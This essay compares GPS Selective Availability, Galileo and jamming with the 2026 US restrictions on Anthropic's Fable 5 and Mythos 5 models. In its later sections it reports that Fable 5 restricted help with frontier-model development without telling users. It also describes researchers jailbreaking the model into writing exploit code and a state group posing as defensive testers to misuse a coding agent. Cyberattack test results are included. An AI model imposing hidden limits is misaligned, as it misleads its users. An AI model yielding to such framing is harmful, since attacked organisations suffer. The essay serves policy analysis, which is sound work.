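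Ricanati valued the time saved in the first year at $268 million, in 2000 dollars, using a government estimate that air travellers valued their time at $28.60 an hour. At that rate, an average saving of 37 seconds for roughly 620 million passengers a year comes to only about $180 million, so the higher figure presumably relies on Ricanati's separate estimates for different months and flight lengths.

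A more basic weakness is that the study had no comparable group of flights in 2000 without the better signal, so anything else that changed that spring could have affected the result. Subtracting one delay from the other also amounts to comparing a flight's actual duration with its scheduled duration. If airlines had allowed more time in their schedules, flights would have appeared to save time without flying any faster. Ricanati assumed that all flights benefited immediately, although some aircraft may have lacked GPS receivers, and Aviation Today expected most users to notice little difference in daily operations at first. The result is suggestive, but it does not reliably measure what ending the degradation was worth, even for airlines.

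### Galileo and other rival systems

Europe built its own system even though the free GPS signal had become more accurate. The European Commission had proposed the system in *Galileo*, published on 10 February 1999. Europe had earlier explored both an international system and a share in GPS, but Weeden reports that the United States blocked both. *Prioritise satellite technology says Commission*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, described the aim as avoiding dependence on American and Russian satellites "over which Europe has no control".

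Selective Availability was one of Europe's grievances. In *Galileo*, a doctoral study of the programme, Gleason (2009) cites the political scientist Kazuto Suzuki's view that Europeans originally intended Galileo partly as a bargaining chip to end the deliberate errors. When Clinton ended them, European governments lost a major argument for a project they could no longer easily cancel. Suzuki nevertheless thought commerce and autonomy were the main motives.

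The dispute then moved from accuracy to jamming. Europe planned to put Galileo's restricted government signal on the same frequencies as M-code. Weeden explains that this would let the EU promote Galileo as "jam-proof", since the United States could not jam the European signal without jamming its own. On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defense, wrote to European defence ministers to object. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes his concern about "security ramifications for future NATO operations".

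The letter arrived just before European transport ministers met to discuss Galileo's next phase. In a note reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*, the Commission called the American move "unjustified" and said acceptable technical solutions were possible. French President Jacques Chirac warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they gave up Galileo and other space projects, The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported. Weeden judges that American attempts to dissuade Europe only strengthened support for the programme. The EU approved Galileo's development in March 2002.

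The two sides settled the matter in June 2004, when Europe agreed to move its restricted signal off M-code. This restored the United States' ability to jam one signal without jamming the other. The two sides also agreed to make their civilian signals work together, and the United States offered to share technical expertise. In a new GPS policy that December, President George W. Bush accepted that GPS would be one of several systems and would have to compete for civilian users.

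Europe's fear of being denied GPS was a real motive for Galileo, and the plan to overlap M-code is the clearest evidence of it. But Gleason judged that transport policy, economic integration and commercial hopes mattered most in 1999, and that security and political independence mattered more in 2002, a weighing he calls subjective. Europe approved Galileo in 2002, almost two years after the degradation ended, which suggests that American control of GPS troubled Europeans more than the inaccuracy did.

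The evidence for China and India is thinner. One popular but undocumented story is that China built BeiDou because the United States cut off GPS during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis and Chinese missiles went astray. Another undocumented claim is that the United States refused India GPS data during its 1999 war with Pakistan in Kargil. China had already begun BeiDou in 1994, so the alleged cut-off could at most have strengthened its resolve. India approved its regional system in 2006, seven years after Kargil. In 1999, Indian troops with commercial receivers could use the same degraded civilian signal as everyone else, so a refusal might have concerned the military signal or other data without interrupting the public service.

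A country could want its own satellite navigation system without ever having been denied GPS. The Soviet Union began developing GLONASS in 1976, before the Pentagon announced Selective Availability. China could see the same military advantages in having its own system, and the same risk in relying on a potential enemy's satellites.

### The 2007 decision and today's interference

For several years after 2000, the United States could still have brought the deliberate errors back. Aviation Today reported that the Defense Department was thought to have reserved the right to do so. Manufacturers therefore expected to keep complex software for correcting the errors, even though they had no live degraded signal to test it on.

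In September 2007, the government announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without Selective Availability, the feature that could degrade the signal worldwide. *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, says the purchase would make the 2000 decision permanent and remove a source of uncertainty for civilian users. The United States kept the ability to jam the signal regionally.

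Bond had warned in November 2000 that if jamming was dependable enough to protect soldiers, an airliner with no other means of navigation was unsafe. He also worried about telephone networks, power grids and banks that relied on GPS for timing. The satellite signal was so weak that, by his figures, a 5-watt jammer could overpower a simple receiver from up to 200 kilometres away.

Weeden finds that navigation warfare gave the Defense Department a reason not to protect civilian signals against attack. Many American security officials at the time also believed that only the United States would be able to conduct such warfare effectively. Other countries and private individuals have since gained the ability to jam GPS, or to spoof it by broadcasting false signals that make a receiver report the wrong position or time. Cooperation after the 2004 agreement made civilian signals more vulnerable,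 because countries placed them on similar frequencies and an attacker could jam them all at once.

OpsGroup, an association of people who work in international flight operations, found in 2024 that GPS interference was affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly around the Middle East, the Black Sea and Russia. It concluded that the disruption to airliners was a side effect of nearby armed conflicts. Ending Selective Availability did not cause this interference, since the degraded signal had been just as easy to jam. Better protection for civilian signals might have spared some of those flights, but it would also have made the signals harder for the United States to jam.

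## What the GPS precedents are used to argue about access to AI

In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off access to two AI models, and writers on both sides of the Atlantic cited GPS to explain what might follow. The American company Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were frontier models, among the most capable at the time. They were also hosted, which means they ran on the provider's computers and the provider could limit, change or end a customer's access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strict safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

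### The June 2026 order

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect at once. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

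Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. The letter did not explain what had prompted the concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also trained a new safeguard against the technique before the government relented.

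Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) puts the length of the order at 18 days, while Porteous and Kaplan say that the government removed the controls after 19. According to Anthropic's notices, the controls ran for 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June, but customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Mythos 5 returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic restored access to some American organisations before the controls ended.

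The order named only Anthropic, and Porteous and Kaplan add that other companies were unaffected. But Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The government had built GPS and could change the signal directly, but in June it had to act through a private company, using a law meant for exports. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper, that foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export before. Several other companies were selling models nearly as good, whereas GPS had no comparable competitor while Selective Availability was on, except arguably Russia's GLONASS.

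### Benefits that nobody foresaw

The most optimistic use of the GPS story predates the order. In an essay called "Informational GPS", Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the writer Greg Beato argue that language models help people find their way through information much as GPS helps them find their way through a city. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their claim that GPS "experienced a Cambrian explosion of innovation" after the United States stopped degrading the signal. Hoffman and Beato therefore want governments to favour broad, hands-on access to AI, so that individuals can discover uses for themselves.

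GPS acquired uses that its early supporters did not mention. Reagan's 1983 statement mentioned only aircraft, while Porteous and Kaplan list ride-hailing, food delivery and self-steering tractors among the uses that now depend on the civilian signal. But Hoffman and Beato start their account late, since GPS already had millions of users before the degradation ended. The $1.4 trillion estimate that Wladawsky-Berger cites also does not measure the effect of ending it.

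If nobody can predict what people will do with a new capability, that includes the harmful uses. Officials deciding about GPS at least had RAND's 1995 study, which modelled the weapons they feared and found the existing threat minor. The evidence on AI is less reassuring. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's own assessments found the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Hoffman and Beato reply that people remember GPS for its benefits and not for disruptions to security or navigation. That was accurate for its first decades, but GPS interference has since become a regular problem for airliners.

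GPS is also a reasonable precedent for offering a hosted model widely and watching what happens, but a poor one for publishing a model's parameters. *The Global Impact of Open Data*, from Open Data's Impact, describes GPS as a service, "like a dial-tone". The United States let everyone use the signal but kept control of the satellites, and for several years after 2000 it could still have brought the errors back. Developers of hosted models keep similar control, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and alter a copy, and the developer cannot take it back.

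For open-weight models, Woodward and Rogoyski use a different precedent, American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Those controls failed because people could copy and share the software at almost no cost.

Even for hosted models, the comparison fails because each additional user adds to the cost. A GPS signal can serve another million users at no extra cost, but an AI model uses computing power for every answer, so an AI company that dropped every safeguard might still have to ration access. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $50 per million output tokens, and warned that it might not have the capacity to keep the model in its ordinary subscriptions.

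### Whether a weaker version buys time

Porteous and Kaplan draw a more cautious lesson from the same history. They write that Selective Availability "was not a failure", because officials had legitimate fears about misuse and the restriction stayed in place while engineers developed better protection. They connect this with "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government for the means to slow the automation of AI research. They argue that limits on everyone may be useful at first, but that governments and companies should use the time to develop narrower ones.

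The main AI example is how Fable 5 handles dangerous subjects. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request. At launch, if they detected cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. The same happened when a user seemed to be collecting answers to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic told users about each switch and reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved one.

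Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resemble the two GPS services quite closely, since one system serves everybody and authorised users get the full version. But Selective Availability made every civilian position less accurate, for hikers and missile designers alike. Fable 5's classifiers don't affect most of its work, so they restrict the average user much less. They restrict biologists more, because most biology questions triggered the safeguards at launch.

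An early safeguard in Fable 5 came closer to Selective Availability. Anthropic at first limited the model's help with developing frontier models without telling users. After complaints, it made the restriction visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". GPS users at least knew that the government was degrading the signal, even if they could not tell how large the error was at any moment.

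A weaker version gains more time when it is harder to get round. Differential GPS defeated Selective Availability because a receiver at a known location could measure the error. Someone who gets a weaker answer about a computer virus has no such reference point, so they have to use another model or trick the classifiers, which is called jailbreaking. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test before launch. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

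Porteous and Kaplan contrast Selective Availability with the encryption of the military signal, which held up better. Restricting Mythos 5 to approved customers resembles encryption because both limit access by who the user is. A classifier has to judge what a request is for, which is harder. Codeless tracking partly got around the encryption, but it was little help to anyone guiding a weapon. Narrow jailbreaks may be similar. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak that led to the June order gave access to work that other models could already do, and shutting down the model for everyone was disproportionate.

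The GPS record is weaker evidence that delaying accurate civilian access was worthwhile. According to RAND, degrading the civilian signal mattered mainly for some cruise missile attacks, and differential corrections could undo even that effect. No one has shown that the degradation prevented an attack. Porteous and Kaplan write that Air Force engineers had developed regional jamming by the early 1990s. If so, the degradation continued for most of a decade after its replacement was developed, partly because of testing and bureaucratic caution.

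Time was still useful once there was a deadline. Clinton's 1996 policy told the military to prepare for Selective Availability to end within ten years, and it was ready in four. Porteous and Kaplan complain that AI has no such arrangement. They say research into longer-lasting protections, such as ways to verify how someone is using computing power, is done "on the budget and timescale of a side project", and they want Congress to fund more of it. Kaplan works for a venture capital firm that invests in national-security start-ups, so he is not disinterested, but the comparison with 1996 supports his argument.

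Anthropic has loosened its restrictions much faster than the Pentagon did. On 7 August it announced changes that, in its tests, sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model, which by then was the newer Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some users would also see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The company was under commercial pressure to loosen the safeguards, and one founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them.

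### Weaker chips for China

The United States has also allowed companies to sell weaker AI hardware to a rival. After the government tightened its export limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers. The H20 could do about 15 percent as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, but it moved data to and from memory slightly faster, so it was good for running large models but poor for training them. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 too, and that July it said it would grant them.

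Porteous and Kaplan do not mention these chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski discuss chip controls without comparing them to Selective Availability. Both policies fail if the reduced version is still good enough for the use they are meant to prevent. The H20 could still run models, and the degraded GPS signal was still accurate enough to hit an airfield. But the government could change the GPS errors at any time, whereas a chip's performance is fixed when it leaves the factory. Buyers can partly make up for slow chips by using more of them, though this takes more power and equipment.

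Hosted models would let Washington combine the two approaches. An article in Chicago Policy Review predicts "export-grade intelligence", in which different countries get different versions of the same American model and the provider can alter each one after delivery. The article compares this to fighter jets, since the United States has sometimes kept the best equipment for itself and sold allies something less capable. Selective Availability is a better match, because a jet is largely fixed once the buyer has it.

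### Denying access to particular users

Porteous and Kaplan favour what they call targeted denial over limits on everyone. AI companies would check who their customers are, refuse service to known bad actors and monitor how people use the models. They see this as the equivalent of regional GPS jamming.

Companies that host AI models have accounts, payment details and a record of each request, which gives them more control over access than the Pentagon had over GPS. GPS receivers send nothing back, so the military could not know who was using the signal and could deny it only by area. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, and it lets people with a legitimate defensive purpose apply for fewer cybersecurity restrictions on its Opus models.

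The June order showed the limits of this approach. Lutnick wanted to deny the models to one group of people, but Anthropic could not tell who belonged to that group, so it had to deny them to everyone. Better identity checks might have kept American customers online, but they would not have stopped a capable impostor. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The group worked through ordinary commercial accounts and got the model to help by presenting the work as defensive testing.

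Customer checks also do nothing about open-weight models, whose users need no account with the developer. How much this matters depends on how far those models lag behind. In July 2026 British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
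|---|---|---|
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model could run code of its choice through a browser flaw | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got those results. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Restricting the best closed models still denied attackers some capability on these tasks, but completing one attack in ten is already a serious capability in a model anyone can download. The figures are from July, and developers of both open and closed models have released stronger ones since, so the gap may have changed.

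GPS changed slowly enough for the government to spend years on a single policy. An AI restriction can lose its purpose in months if an open-weight model matches the restricted one, and a new model can create a need for another restriction just as quickly.

### Whether allies will build their own

Woodward and Rogoyski, who worry more about allies than about adversaries, argue that just the possibility of losing GPS led allies and rivals to spend a combined tens of billions of dollars on alternatives, because American assurances were never fully credible. They expect the same with AI and think the credibility problem is worse, because the models belong to private firms that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to a government.

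This oversimplifies the history. Fear of losing access to GPS strengthened the case for Galileo, but Europe also had economic and political motives, and Russia and China had their own military reasons for building satellite navigation systems.

The reactions to the June order sound like the ones that helped Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Jindal, in *Border Control at the AI Frontier*, points out that the order treated a British national and a Chinese national alike, and lists Galileo among France's earlier attempts to avoid depending on American technology. Australia's defence minister said his country should "build some agency" in AI, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI*. *Open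 platforms beat power plays*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the events of June sped up efforts by businesses and governments to secure AI that nobody else can turn off. So far, these reactions mostly show what people want. Europe took three years from proposing Galileo to approving its development, and few governments could have finished planning a comparable AI project within months.

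Cost is the main reason to doubt that they will follow Galileo's example. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would be about 14 times as high after three years. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the European Union plans four or five centres of about that size, using imported chips. One American company, SpaceXAI, already has about 550,000 chips in a single cluster.

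Catching up in AI also differs from catching up in satellite navigation because the best models keep improving. Galileo's engineers had a fairly steady target, and a system about as accurate as GPS would stay useful for years. A country that matched today's best AI model would have to spend even more to match the next one. Matching last year's capability is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, a reduction of about 95 percent over three years. Older models can handle many routine defensive tasks, such as sorting through security logs, but may be inadequate against an attacker with a newer model.

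Woodward and Rogoyski accept this and conclude that training a frontier model is out of reach for countries starting with little or no capability. They recommend that such countries buy enough computing power to run open-weight or licensed models themselves, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American attempt to control access could leave allies relying on China for their backup. That would be worse for the United States than Galileo, which belonged to its European allies and which it eventually persuaded them to make compatible with GPS.

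Allies could also bargain for more dependable access. The United States Studies Centre argues that Australia should focus on influencing how the United States shares its models. Chicago Policy Review wants Washington to tell allies in advance what level of capability they will get, when it might restrict access, and what protection they have against a sudden cut-off. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on sharing the technology with others. Europe and the United States reached a similar bargain over satellite signals in 2004, but only after Europe had committed to building its own system.
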